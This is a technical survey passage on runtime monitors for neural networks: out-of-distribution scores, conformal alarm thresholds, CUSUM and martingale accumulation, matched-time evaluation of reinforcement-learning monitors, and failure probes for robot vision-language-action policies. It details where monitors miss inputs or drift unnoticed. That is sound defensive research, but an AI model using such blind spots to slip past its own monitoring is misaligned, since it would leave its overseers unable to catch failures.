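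To estimate how much of the error comes from missing information, Li and colleagues trained an oracle, a linear classifier that learns from the features of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures. A real monitor has no examples of the unfamiliar pictures it will receive. The features came from four ImageNet networks, and the unfamiliar pictures came from three sets: new object classes (ImageNet-OOD), surface patterns (Textures), and plants and animals (iNaturalist). On held-out pictures from the harder sets, even the oracle could not cleanly separate familiar from unfamiliar. Li and colleagues attribute its shortfall, 1 minus its AUROC, to indistinguishable features.

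They then measured how much irrelevant features worsen detection by Mahalanobis distance. For each set of unfamiliar pictures, they found the main directions of variation in the familiar and unfamiliar features together, and kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the best AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average.

Suppose Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of 0.75 on all features and 0.86 on the best directions, and the oracle has an AUROC of 0.92. The total error is 0.25, of which indistinguishable features account for 0.08, irrelevant features for 0.11, and other causes for 0.06. In the two vision transformers that the researchers tested, irrelevant features explained nearly all of the gap between Mahalanobis distance and the oracle.

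Irrelevant dimensions make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect because they add variation to the distances of familiar ones. If the features of familiar inputs follow a bell-shaped distribution in d dimensions, their squared Mahalanobis distance averages d, with a standard deviation of √(2d). Displacing an input by five standard deviations in one direction, as with the point (0, 0.5), adds about 25 to its squared distance. With 32 dimensions, the standard deviation of the squared distance is 8, and the AUROC is roughly 0.95. With 2,048 dimensions, the standard deviation is 64, and the same displacement gives an AUROC of about 0.61.

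Which directions are useful depends on the unfamiliar inputs, which nobody knows in advance. In one of the transformers, the 32 directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection of the other two sets considerably worse. ViM and relative Mahalanobis distance are meant to discount uninformative directions using only familiar data. Relative Mahalanobis distance does this by comparing the distance to a class with the distance to the training data as a whole. On transformers, neither method did much better than plain Mahalanobis distance, and sometimes they did worse.

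Li and colleagues call the linear oracle's error irreducible for any feature-based method, which is too strong. Suppose a single feature puts two familiar classes at −1 and 1 and unfamiliar inputs at 0. No linear classifier beats chance, but distance to the nearest class mean separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs perfectly. A linear oracle is probably a much better guide with hundreds of features, and Li and colleagues describe it as a proxy. The dimension-picking result does not depend on the oracle.

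Output scores have a different problem, because a network's confidence can be low on familiar inputs and high on unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet pictures show objects from several classes, which lowers networks' confidence even though the pictures are familiar by definition. Output scores separated these pictures from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. On the "striped" pictures in Textures, all the output scores did about as well as chance. Across 14 networks, the average FPR@95 of these scores was over 60%.

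The same study also tests a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Its FPR@95 was above 95% on SNLI and 92% on QNLI, two other collections of sentence pairs. SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so accepting its sentences may well be correct. The QNLI result is better evidence of a failure, because that collection pairs questions with possible answers.

### Attempts to repair the scores

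Li and colleagues also tested the usual remedies. Adding Mahalanobis distance to MSP helped some networks on Textures but gave no clear advantage on the other two sets. Outlier exposure, which trains the network to give low confidence on a collection of unfamiliar pictures, improved detection of most new classes. But it cut accuracy on familiar classes under changed conditions by more than 10%, because the network began giving low confidence on pictures it could otherwise have classified.

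An extra class for "anything else" worked only when its training examples resembled the unfamiliar inputs that came later. One network was trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It then correctly assigned bottles and cans to that class, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups.

Bayesian methods estimate how uncertain a network's weights are, given limited data. That uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows, even though there are as many unfamiliar inputs as before. In a test with three classes, detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse as the amount of familiar data grew.

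Even with an exact model of the familiar data, the best score depends on what the unfamiliar inputs look like. In an example from the paper, familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Scoring each input x by how improbable it is under the familiar curve gives an AUROC of 0.86. Using x itself as the score gives 0.92, because the unfamiliar inputs tend to be larger. If they were centred on −2 instead, using x would give 0.08.

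Larger networks and more training data help. But with the largest DINOv2 model, the oracle still had an error of over 5% on ImageNet-OOD, and the best practical score performed much worse than the oracle.

### More layers, other networks and a different target

Other research partly answers this criticism, though not in direct reply to it. Jimenez and Katzfuss, for example, used earlier layers. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, compared 21 scores and concluded that those using richer internal representations held up better when the training method changed. GRAM, which uses statistics from shallow to deep layers, lost almost no performance on more accurate networks. GEN and KL-matching also lost almost none, though they use only the output, so the number of layers cannot be the whole explanation. Using more layers also adds dimensions, most of which are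 irrelevant to any particular unfamiliar input.

A second network can supply information that the first never learned, as the frozen DINOv2 filter did for foreign domains. Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, instead looked for evidence of novelty in the input itself. They used a type of network whose whole computation on a given picture can be summarised as a single matrix, which shows the parts of the picture the network used. They measure the angle between the picture and this summary, which is large when the network left much of the picture unused, and add this measure to an ordinary nearest-neighbour score.

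They report up to 40% fewer missed anomalies on difficult tests, but the average improvement is small. Across eight datasets, their AUROC results average 0.946, compared with 0.939 for the strongest earlier method, although they claim an average gain of more than 2.5 points in the text.

NegLabel, one of the methods tested in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026), uses a network that matches pictures with text. It measures a picture's similarity to the names of the known classes and to a long list of other words. If A is the total similarity to the class names and B the total similarity to the other words, the picture is suspicious when A / (A + B) is low. This comes closer to the question that Li and colleagues want answered, because it compares the known classes with explicit alternatives. However, the method keeps the words least similar to the class names, so its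 list tends to leave out close relatives of the known classes, which are the hardest cases.

Guérin and colleagues recommend detecting likely errors instead of unfamiliar inputs. Some of the failures described above then become useful warnings. For example, a classifier is more likely to mislabel a picture with several objects, so a high score is appropriate even though the picture is familiar.

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) found that simple scores based on output probabilities did best at catching misclassified familiar pictures, in both convolutional networks and transformers.

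Detecting errors instead of novelty does not help with the dog example, though. The classifier is wrong about every dog, but an error detector that uses the same features has no more evidence of this than a novelty detector does.

### Which scores do best

Kim and Yoon compared 17 scores on ImageNet with one convolutional network, ResNet-50, and two transformers, Swin-B and ViT-B. They followed *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark that standardises the networks, datasets and tuning. The table gives averages over the three networks for eight of the scores. The near cases come from two image datasets and the far cases from three.

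| Score | AUROC, near | AUROC, far | FPR@95, near | FPR@95, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.748 | 0.847 | 78% | 58% |
| Energy | 0.668 | 0.781 | 82% | 62% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.737 | 0.898 | 82% | 50% |
| Alignment and feature length | 0.757 | 0.915 | 78% | 43% |
| ViM | 0.761 | 0.925 | 77% | 40% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.712 | 0.862 | 79% | 52% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.785 | 0.939 | 70% | 32% |
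| MahaVar | 0.800 | 0.944 | 67% | 30% |

Müller and Hein's Mahalanobis++ rescales every feature vector to length 1 before measuring the distance, which raised the near AUROC from 0.712 to 0.785. Kim and Yoon's MahaVar also uses the variance of an input's distances to all the class means. A familiar input is close to one mean and far from the rest, so its distances vary a lot. The variance is a poor score by itself, with an average AUROC of 0.599, and adding it brings only a small gain. Kim and Yoon chose the variance's weight using unfamiliar validation pictures from OpenImage-O, which also supplies one of the far test sets.

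The results behind these averages differ greatly between networks. SCALE and ASH-S, which adjust the activations before computing the energy score, did best on ResNet-50. On Swin-B, SCALE had an AUROC of 0.636 and ASH-S had an AUROC of 0.232, which is so far below 0.5 that ASH-S must usually have rated unfamiliar pictures as more normal than familiar ones. Both scores did similarly badly on ViT-B. An engineer who chose a score based on ResNet-50 results and then switched to a transformer could end up with a monitor that performs worse than chance.

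How a network is trained affects how well these scores work, even when the architecture stays the same. Krumpl and colleagues ran their 21 scores on 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but by different methods. As accuracy rose to the 76.2% of the standard version, the average AUROC tended to rise too. Beyond that point it fell slightly, with a correlation of −0.08 between accuracy and AUROC. The decline was pronounced for SCALE and ReAct. Techniques such as MixUp and CutMix, which blend training pictures, make networks more accurate but compress their features, so the features of familiar and unfamiliar pictures overlap more. A team that retrains a classifier to make it more accurate should test its monitor again.

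Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that the best type of score also depends on how far the inputs are from the training data. For convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes did best on inputs near the training data, while scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive on inputs farther away. For fine-tuned transformers, the best scores were mostly those that measure the part of the features outside a main subspace.

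They also tried to use eight measurements of a network's neural collapse to predict which scores would suit it. They fitted the predictor on one type of convolutional network, VGG-13, and applied it to another, ResNet-18. The gap between its shortlists and the best available score was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for the strongest fixed choice. This comparison favours the predictor because it counts only the best score on each shortlist, which a user would still have to identify. Still, the result suggests that measurements on familiar data can narrow the choice.

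No single score is therefore best across architectures and training methods. Mahalanobis distance on rescaled features is a reasonable first choice for networks trained on ImageNet. Results on the hardest near cases support this choice, although the method achieves little on them.

Rozumnyi and colleagues built such a test from mistakes in ImageNet. Its validation set includes pictures that belong to none of the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb (an aquarium fish) labeled "electric ray". The researchers checked 2,597 doubtful pictures and kept the 655 for which annotators agreed on a class outside ImageNet. These pictures come from the same collection as the familiar ones, so a detector cannot rely on differences in style between datasets.

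The paper reports tests of 21 scores on eight classifiers. A score from the Mahalanobis family did best on six of the eight, but the best combination of score and classifier still had an FPR@95 of 64.4%, and the best figure for ResNet-50 was 80.2%. No method in the paper, including those that match pictures with text, got below 51%. The test is harder than most real deployments, because the people who labelled ImageNet had already misjudged each of these pictures. But a system that has to detect classes closely related to the known ones will face inputs of this kind.

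### Simple patterns that distance scores miss

Distance scores can also miss inputs that look nothing like the training data. In *Breaking Semantic Hegemony*, Peng, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave handwritten digits to a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. With thresholds set to accept 95% of CIFAR-100 images, nearest-neighbour distance accepted 31.3% of the digits (its FPR@95), and Mahalanobis distance accepted all of them.

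They attribute this to neural collapse, which concentrates most of the variation among features in the directions that separate classes. An unfamiliar input may differ mainly in the remaining directions, where normal variation is small. In the two-dimensional example, the point (0, 0.5) is five standard deviations out along the second axis. Ordinary distance treats that half unit the same as half a unit along the first axis, where a difference of that size is common.

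Their method, D-KNN, splits the features into the main subspace and the remainder, and measures a nearest-neighbour distance in each. It then converts each distance to a number of standard deviations above its normal average:

score = α (s_main − m_main) / σ_main + (1 − α) (s_rest − m_rest) / σ_rest

Here, s is the distance, m and σ are its mean and standard deviation on familiar data, and α sets the balance between the two parts. D-KNN cut the FPR@95 on the digits from 31.3% to 2.3%. On pictures with simulated sensor noise, it raised the AUROC from 0.797 to 0.949.

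The explanation fits the nearest-neighbour result but not the Mahalanobis one, because Mahalanobis distance already divides by the normal variation in each direction. The failure is also limited to certain scores. On the same network, MSP accepted only 2.8% of the digits and the energy score accepted 0.01%.

The ranking was reversed for photographed house numbers. The energy score accepted 87.2% of them, compared with 42.1% for nearest-neighbour distance and 44.3% for Mahalanobis distance. A monitor that raised an alarm when either the energy score or the nearest-neighbour distance was high would have caught almost all the digits and more than half of the house numbers. But if each score rejects 5% of normal pictures, the two together can reject up to 10%.

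## From a score to an alarm during a run

Engineers rarely have examples of the failures they want a monitor to catch, so they usually set its alarm threshold from normal runs alone. They record the monitor's scores on normal runs, such as robot episodes without faults or tasks an agent completed successfully, and use a high quantile of those scores as the threshold. At the 95% quantile, 95% of the recorded scores lie at or below the threshold.

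### A bound on false alarms

New normal scores can exceed that quantile more often than the recorded scores do. Suppose there are 20 recorded scores, so that the 95% quantile is the 19th smallest. A new normal score is equally likely to fall in any of the 21 positions below, between or above them. Two of these positions are above the 19th score, so the chance of a false alarm is 2/21, or 9.5%, almost twice the intended 5%.

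Conformal calibration corrects for this. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the rule for n recorded scores and a target false-alarm rate α:

threshold = the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score

The half-brackets mean rounding up. With 20 scores and a target of 5%, the expression inside them is 19.95, so the threshold is the 20th smallest score and the chance of a false alarm is 1/21, or 4.8%. The bound holds for any network and any kind of score, whatever the shape of the distribution.

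Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, express the same idea as a p-value. With higher scores meaning more abnormal, it is

p = (1 + number of recorded scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1)

and the monitor raises an alarm when p is at most α. The smallest possible value is 1/(n + 1), so a false-alarm rate of 1% takes at least 99 recorded scores.

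The bound covers only false alarms, so a monitor that returned random numbers would satisfy it, as would one that reads a collapsed representation and catches nothing. The bound also holds only on average over the calibration sets an engineer might have collected. With 1,000 recorded scores and a target of 10%, the actual false-alarm rate for a particular set is typically between 8% and 12%. Bates and colleagues point out that a company with a single "unlucky" set could have too many false alarms for as long as it uses that set. They offer a stricter version that holds for, say, 95% of calibration sets, but it can miss more real outliers.

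The false-alarm rate is also an average over normal inputs. If 95% of an aircraft's normal flights are by day and 5% are at night, a monitor could flag every night flight and no day flight and still meet a 5% bound. Calibrating a separate threshold for each group fixes this, if the engineer knows which groups matter and has enough runs from each.

### Dependent steps and changing conditions

The counting argument works only if the new score is equally likely to take any place in the ordering. This holds if the recorded and new scores are exchangeable, meaning that the sequence would be just as probable in any other order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but scores from successive steps of a run usually aren't.

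A robot's camera images at steps 200 and 201 are almost identical, so if one score is high, the next probably is too. Thirty clean runs of 500 steps provide 15,000 scores, but if the scores vary mainly between runs, they contain little more information than 30 scores would. Also, if scores normally climb towards the end of a task, a threshold set from all steps together will produce most of its false alarms there.

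Conditions can also change between calibration and use. The tutorial gives a bound for independent scores whose distribution drifts:

false-alarm rate ≤ α + 2 Σ wᵢ εᵢ

Here εᵢ measures how far the conditions behind recorded score i differ from the present ones, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), and wᵢ is that score's weight in computing the quantile. The weights add up to almost 1. If every recorded score has an ε of 0.1 and the target rate is 5%, the actual rate could reach 25% in the worst case. Nobody knows ε in practice, so the bound is hard to use as a guarantee.

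Giving recent scores more weight reduces the sum. According to *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022), the error stays small under slow drift if the weights fade with age, and becomes small again after a sudden change once plenty of new data has arrived. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) uses such weighted quantiles to set alarms on time series.

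Reweighting can seriously weaken a safety monitor, because a joint that slowly wears out also changes the recent scores, and a threshold that follows them may never be crossed. It seems safer to add recent runs to the calibration set only after someone has confirmed that they went well.

### A small rate over many steps

A false-alarm rate that looks low for one step can be useless for a whole run. If the rate is 1% per step and a run has 500 independent steps, the chance of at least one false alarm is

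1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

so 99.3% of perfectly normal runs would trigger an alarm, with five alarms per run on average. To keep false alarms to 1% of runs, the rate per step, a, has to satisfy 1 − (1 − a)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.01, which gives about 0.00002, or 1 in 50,000.

When steps depend on each other, false alarms tend to cluster, so fewer runs have one than if the steps were independent. Engineers seldom know enough to say how many fewer. However the steps depend on each other, a false alarm rate of 1 in 50,000 per step keeps the chance of any false alarm in a 500-step run to at most 1%, because that chance cannot exceed 500 times the rate per step. But a conformal threshold that strict requires at least 49,999 recorded scores, and they would have to be exchangeable.

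Calibrating on whole runs avoids the problem. The engineer takes the highest score from each clean run and applies the conformal rule to these maxima. Steps within a run can then depend on each other in any way, as long as the runs are exchangeable, and 99 clean runs are enough to limit false alarms to 1% of runs. This makes the alarm less sensitive, because the threshold has to lie above the highest score of nearly every clean run.

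Even a low rate per run can produce mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose 1 run in 1,000 fails, and a monitor catches 90% of failures and flags 5% of good runs. In 100,000 runs there are 100 failures, of which it catches 90. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 good runs. Precision is therefore

90 / (90 + 4,995) ≈ 1.8%

or about one real failure in every 56 alarms. To reach a precision of 50% with the same share of failures caught, the monitor could flag only about 0.09% of good runs. An alarm with 1.8% precision still raises the estimated chance of failure 18-fold, from 0.1%, and that can be reason enough to delay an action that nobody could undo.

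Bates and colleagues show how to directly limit the share of alarms that are false, using the standard Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. In a batch of m cases, it flags the k cases with the smallest p-values, where k is the largest number for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kα/m. On average, at most a share α of the flagged cases are normal. If a batch of 1,000 runs contains one failure and α is 10%, flagging only that run requires a p-value of at most 1 in 10,000, which is possible only with at least 9,999 clean runs for calibration. Because the procedure needs the whole batch, it suits an audit of finished runs better than a decision during one.

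### Accumulating evidence

A monitor that applies a threshold to each step's score separately cannot use patterns across steps, even though ten slightly high scores in a row may be much better evidence of trouble than one very high score.

The simplest remedy is a moving average of the last L scores. If the noise is independent from one score to the next, setting L = 20 shrinks it by a factor of √20, or about 4.5, so the threshold can be much closer to the normal average. But after something goes wrong, the moving average still includes normal scores for up to 19 steps, which delays the alarm.

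The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, has no fixed window. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954. In a common version, the running total g changes at each step t according to

gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + sₜ − m − k)

where s is the score, m its normal average, and k a small allowance that keeps ordinary fluctuations from adding up. Suppose m is 0.3, k is 0.1 and the alarm level is 1. Normal scores of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 give totals of 0, 0.1 and 0. If the scores then rise to 0.6 and stay there, each step adds 0.2, and the alarm comes on the fifth step. A threshold of 0.7 on single scores would never have raised one.

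*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the trade-off between fast detection and false alarms with a simulated series. After 500 observations, the series' average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation, which is too little to see in a plot. With an alarm level of 2, CUSUM detected the change after 60 more observations. Lowering the level to 1 would have made detection faster, but it caused a false alarm at observation 112.

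Gary Lorden gave this trade-off its standard form in 1971. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, he fixed the average time until a false alarm and asked which procedure then has the smallest worst-case delay. For independent observations with known distributions, the answer is essentially CUSUM, with steps given by how much more probable each observation is under the abnormal distribution than under the normal one. As the permitted false-alarm rate per step, α, becomes small, its average delay approaches

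delay ≈ |ln α| / D

and no procedure can do better in the limit. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how strongly each abnormal observation differs from normal ones. For bell-shaped scores whose average moves by d standard deviations, D = d²/2. With one false alarm per 10,000 steps, a shift of two standard deviations takes about 5 steps to detect, a shift of one takes about 18, and a shift of a tenth takes over 1,800. Each further tenfold cut in false alarms adds 2.3/D steps, which is about 5 for a shift of one standard deviation and 460 for a shift of a tenth.

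The acceptable delay depends on when the irreversible action comes. If the database agent misreads a table at step 12 and issues the delete command at step 14, a monitor that needs five abnormal steps before it raises an alarm will be too late. Accumulating scores over several steps is better suited to failures that develop gradually, such as a robot arm drifting off course.

### Betting that the scores are not normal

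A newer approach, the conformal test martingale, combines accumulation with the conformal bound. It works like a gambler's capital, which starts at 1, and at each step the monitor bets that the next p-value will be low. If the scores are exchangeable, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the game is fair and the capital is unlikely ever to become large. According to *Retrain or not retrain* (2021), if the alarm is set at a capital of 100, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the run.

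One fair bet multiplies the capital by 1.5 − p, which averages 1 when p-values are evenly spread. A p-value of 0.05 multiplies the capital by 1.45, so 13 of these in a row raise it from 1 to about 125. That is past the alarm level, so a run can raise an alarm without any single step reaching a p-value of 1 in 50,000.

Fair bets still tend to lose capital over a long normal stretch, because the typical result is worse than the average. With this bet, 500 normal steps would typically leave less than a billionth of the starting capital, and the alarm would then take more than 70 abnormal steps instead of 13. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes a version that mixes in bets restarted at later times. This makes it more sensitive to late changes and keeps the bound. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) applies CUSUM to the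 p-values instead.

The source of the p-values matters more here than for single alarms. If a monitor compares every step with one fixed set of recorded scores, any peculiarity of that set affects all the p-values in the same direction. Bates and colleagues calculated that a test using Fisher's method, which combines p-values, has a false-alarm rate of 20.5% instead of the intended 5% when there are three times as many new scores as recorded ones. Conformal martingales avoid this by adding each new score to the comparison set. Abnormal scores then enter the set too and make later ones look more ordinary, but this effect is small if the change comes after a long normal stretch.

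The scores must still be exchangeable. If the score rose towards the end of every run, it would produce a series of low p-values, and the capital would grow even though nothing was wrong.

### Scores that rise in every run

That kind of climb can also distort published results. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared eight monitors on a simulated moon lander. The lander's policy, the network that chooses its actions, was trained by trial and error (reinforcement learning). They introduced nine kinds of fault, including noisy sensors, a stuck engine and delayed observations, one third of the way through runs of up to 500 steps. The monitors read the lander's recorded states and actions, not the network's activations, but the timing problem is the same for any score.

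Comparing a monitor's scores before and after a fault in the same run can overstate how well it detects the fault, because its scores may rise during the run anyway. On this test, a monitor based on how quickly similar trajectories move apart had an AUROC of 0.90. When Mittag and colleagues applied the same before-and-after labels to runs with no fault, its AUROC was still 0.81, because its score tended to be higher later in a run. A step counter would have an AUROC of 1, since every step after the fault has a higher number than every step before it.

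The remedy is matched-time evaluation. For each run with a fault, the researchers made a clean run with the same random seed and compared scores from the same part of both. For example, they compared the score at step 300 of the faulty run with scores from the same late stretch of the clean one. The trajectory monitor's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.54, close to chance. PEDM, which predicts the next state with a group of networks and measures the error, fell only from 0.94 to 0.87, the best result of the eight methods.

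When a paper reports an AUROC for a monitor that watches runs, readers should therefore check where the normal scores came from. If they came from earlier in the same runs, the AUROC may largely reflect the passage of time. An easy test is to run the monitor on clean runs with an invented fault time. An AUROC well above 0.5 on that test is a reason to discount the published figure.

Even a matched-time AUROC does not show when an alarm would come. PEDM had the highest AUROC, but its alarms came an average of 272 steps after the fault, with runs without an alarm counted as the maximum of 334. The researchers had set its threshold at the highest score in a held-out set of clean data, and most abnormal scores stayed below that for a long time. A monitor using simple statistics of recent observations had a slightly lower AUROC of 0.84, but an average delay of 49 steps. When the fault exaggerated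 the lander's movements, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.93 and a delay of 297 steps, while the simpler monitor had an AUROC of 0.90 and a delay of 27 steps.

A short detection delay can also mislead. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), monitors designed to detect sudden changes nearly always raised an alarm within the first few steps of a run, so their detection times were excellent even though the alarms were uninformative.

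CUSUM did badly on the lander, with a matched-time AUROC of 0.495. It was not the best monitor even for gradual drift, the fault it should be best at detecting. The proof that CUSUM is optimal assumes independent observations and a constant normal average. The lander's state changes throughout a normal descent, so the running total probably included ordinary movement as well as the effects of faults.

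### Fifteen monitors in six environments

The same group applied matched-time evaluation in a larger study, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026). They tested fifteen monitors in six simulated environments: a moon lander, a swinging two-link arm, three walking or running bodies, and a simplified version of the video game Breakout. They trained ten separate policies for each environment and treated each policy as one observation in the statistics, because runs of the same policy are not independent evidence. They chose the severity of the faults before looking at any monitor's results.

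The ACTI monitor uses two networks trained on clean runs. One predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the other predicts the current state from the next state and the same action. At each step, ACTI computes how much better the first network's prediction fits than the second's. It then calculates how many standard deviations this difference is from the clean-run average at that point in the run, and averages the last 20 results.

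The "irreversibility" in the name is a statistical asymmetry between transitions forwards and backwards in time. It doesn't measure lasting harm, so a harmless wobble can score higher than a movement that destroys the robot.

ACTI had the highest average AUROC, 0.958, compared with 0.917 for PEDM. These averages cover the four faults that the researchers could grade reliably in every environment: sensor noise, sensor dropout, a sudden shift in the observations and a stuck actuator. ACTI's lead was largest for the weakest faults, where it scored 0.923 and PEDM scored 0.827.

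The table shows how much individual parts of the design contributed. The first two rows cover only faults of medium severity, and the other rows cover all severities.

| Change to the monitor | Effect on AUROC | Effect on delay |
|---|---|---|
| Average 20 steps instead of using 1 | +0.040 | 4.0 steps longer |
| Use a clean baseline for each time step instead of one for the whole run | +0.009 | 16.4 steps shorter |
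| Include the action in the predictions | +0.010 | 6.4 steps shorter |
| Add the backward network | −0.002, not significant | 2.2 steps longer |

The backward network, the idea behind the method's name, therefore added no measurable improvement, and most of the measured gain came from the moving average. The backward network was meant to cancel out transitions that are hard to predict in either direction, but the baseline for each time step may already do that. The researchers caution that a non-significant difference does not prove that the two versions are equal, but they recommend the forward-only version, which is simpler and raises alarms sooner.

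When the researchers compared later steps with earlier ones, eight of the fifteen monitors, including ACTI and PEDM, significantly "detected" invented faults in clean runs. A pilot used the same kind of comparison with a single policy, and including the action seemed to raise the AUROC by 0.09, nine times the gain in the main study. Without the matched comparison and the forward-only control, the researchers would have reported a much larger effect and credited it to the wrong part of the design.

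ACTI's average delay of 11.1 steps came with frequent false alarms. The researchers set nearly all the thresholds at the 95th percentile of clean scores, so about 5% of clean steps raised an alarm, or 25 steps in a clean run of 500. At that rate, even random scores would raise an alarm within about 20 steps of a fault, on average. A system that stopped at every alarm would probably complete few normal runs, and a threshold strict enough to prevent this would lengthen the delay. Some faults were also hard to detect at any threshold. When observations arrived late, for example, each one still looked normal, and ACTI's AUROC was about 0.68 in the two environments where the researchers could test this.

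A monitor in actual use has no clean version of the same run to compare against. ACTI instead uses a baseline for each time step, which works only if a given step number marks roughly the same point in the task in every run. That may be true of a robot that repeats one movement. But a software agent can reach the same point at step 20 in one run and step 200 in another, so its monitor would need some other measure of progress before engineers could correct for the normal rise and fall of its scores.

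## Monitors that read robot policies

A robot's actions determine what its cameras show next. When an image classifier mislabels one picture, the mistake doesn't affect the next picture, but a robot that reaches too far left must choose its next action from a position that may never have occurred in training. That action is likely to be worse, so a small error can keep growing after the disturbance that caused it has gone.

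This feedback limits when a warning is useful. Suppose a robot arm loosens its grip on a glass at step 100, the glass starts to slip at step 120, and it breaks at step 130. An alarm at step 110 leaves time to put the glass down, while an alarm at step 128 is correct but too late to help. The lead time is the interval between the alarm and the failure. The alarm at step 110 has a lead time of 20 steps if the failure is the break, or 10 if it is the slip. Many tests label only whole runs as successes or failures, so they count both alarms as correct.

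Much of the recent research concerns vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, outputs one action at a time. Models in the π0 family output a chunk of several actions, and the robot carries out some of them before the model plans again.

### Where the signal comes from

A policy computes its internal features anyway, so reading them adds little computation. In *SAFE* (2025), Gu, Ju and colleagues added a small detector that took less than a millisecond per step. But such a detector cannot pick up a difference between inputs that the features don't preserve.

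Disagreement among sampled actions may also be a sign of failure. Many policies generate actions partly at random, so a monitor can draw several from the same observation and measure how much they vary. STAC compares successive plans where they overlap. If one plan covers steps 1 to 16 and the next covers steps 9 to 24, they should roughly agree on steps 9 to 16. But sampling is slow. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), STAC used 256 samples per step and took 1.45 seconds, compared with 0.04 seconds for a learned score. Agreement is also weak evidence that an action is right, because a policy with a collapsed representation can produce the same wrong action every time.

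A monitor can also predict the result of a proposed action and score that result. This could catch a bad action while the scene still looks normal, but only if the predictions stay accurate in unfamiliar conditions.

Finally, a separate vision-language model can monitor the camera images. It doesn't use the policy's features, so it may not fail on the same inputs. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), Park, Li and colleagues tested this by asking Qwen3-VL, an open model with 8 billion parameters, whether the robot was in a failure state. A single "yes" at any step marked the whole run as a failure, so even a low false-alarm rate per query could cause many good runs to be flagged.

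### A probe for the steps before a failure

In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) tested whether OpenVLA's activations differ in the steps before a failure. They used a model fine-tuned on LIBERO-10, a set of ten long simulated tasks, and ran 20 episodes on each of five tasks, or 100 per condition. They changed only the image the policy received. Occlusion covered part of the image with a black rectangle, camera jitter moved the whole image, and colour shift rescaled its colours. Occlusion cut the success rate from 57% to 17%.

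Mahato and Ren recorded activations from one layer at each step and trained a linear probe to recognise steps shortly before a failure. The probe converts a weighted sum of the activations into a probability. They used the simulation log to date each failure to the first dropped object, wrong object or stall in progress, or to the time limit if none of these occurred. Nobody checked these times by hand. They trained the probe with a window of 20 steps before the failure but evaluated it with a window of 15.

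On steps from failed episodes with occlusion, the probe at layer 16 had an AUROC of 0.972. Probes at layers 8 and 10 had AUROCs of 0.952 and 0.801, and the study did not test the other 29 layers. For comparison, Mahato and Ren measured action disagreement by shifting the image slightly several times and computing the variance of the resulting actions. This measure had an AUROC of 0.496, no better than chance.

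The layer-16 probe looks much weaker on AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, where it scored 0.352. AUPRC is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall, and random scores give a value equal to the share of positive cases. In a failed episode of 500 steps, the window before the failure covers about 16 steps, or 3%, so 0.352 is far above chance. But a threshold that caught 13 of those 16 steps and wrongly flagged 5% of the other 484 would produce 24 false detections, so only 35% of the flagged steps would be in the window.

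Mahato and Ren also tested the alarms on clean episodes, which used unaltered images. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from these episodes and required two consecutive scores above it for a warning. The layer-16 probe still raised an average of 3.32 warnings per episode. Some of these may have been correct, since the policy failed in 43 of the 100 clean episodes in the main test. The average is also only a rough guide to how often the probe would raise warnings on new data, because Mahato and Ren counted warnings in the same episodes they used to set the threshold.

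The AUROC of 0.972 is evidence that the probe can separate two groups of recorded steps, but not that it can predict new failures. The training and evaluation episodes used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, and the image alterations were the same at each step, so an evaluation episode could closely repeat one from training. The probe may have learned what the activations look like late in a particular episode, which would not help with a new arrangement of objects. Splitting the data by episode would not solve this if another run recreated the same episode, so a fair test needs new starting positions or seeds.

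The probe might also measure how far the task has progressed, since the positive steps are the last ones in episodes that failed at the time limit. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) makes this explanation more plausible by showing that a linear probe can decode task progress from the activations of π0.5, another VLA.

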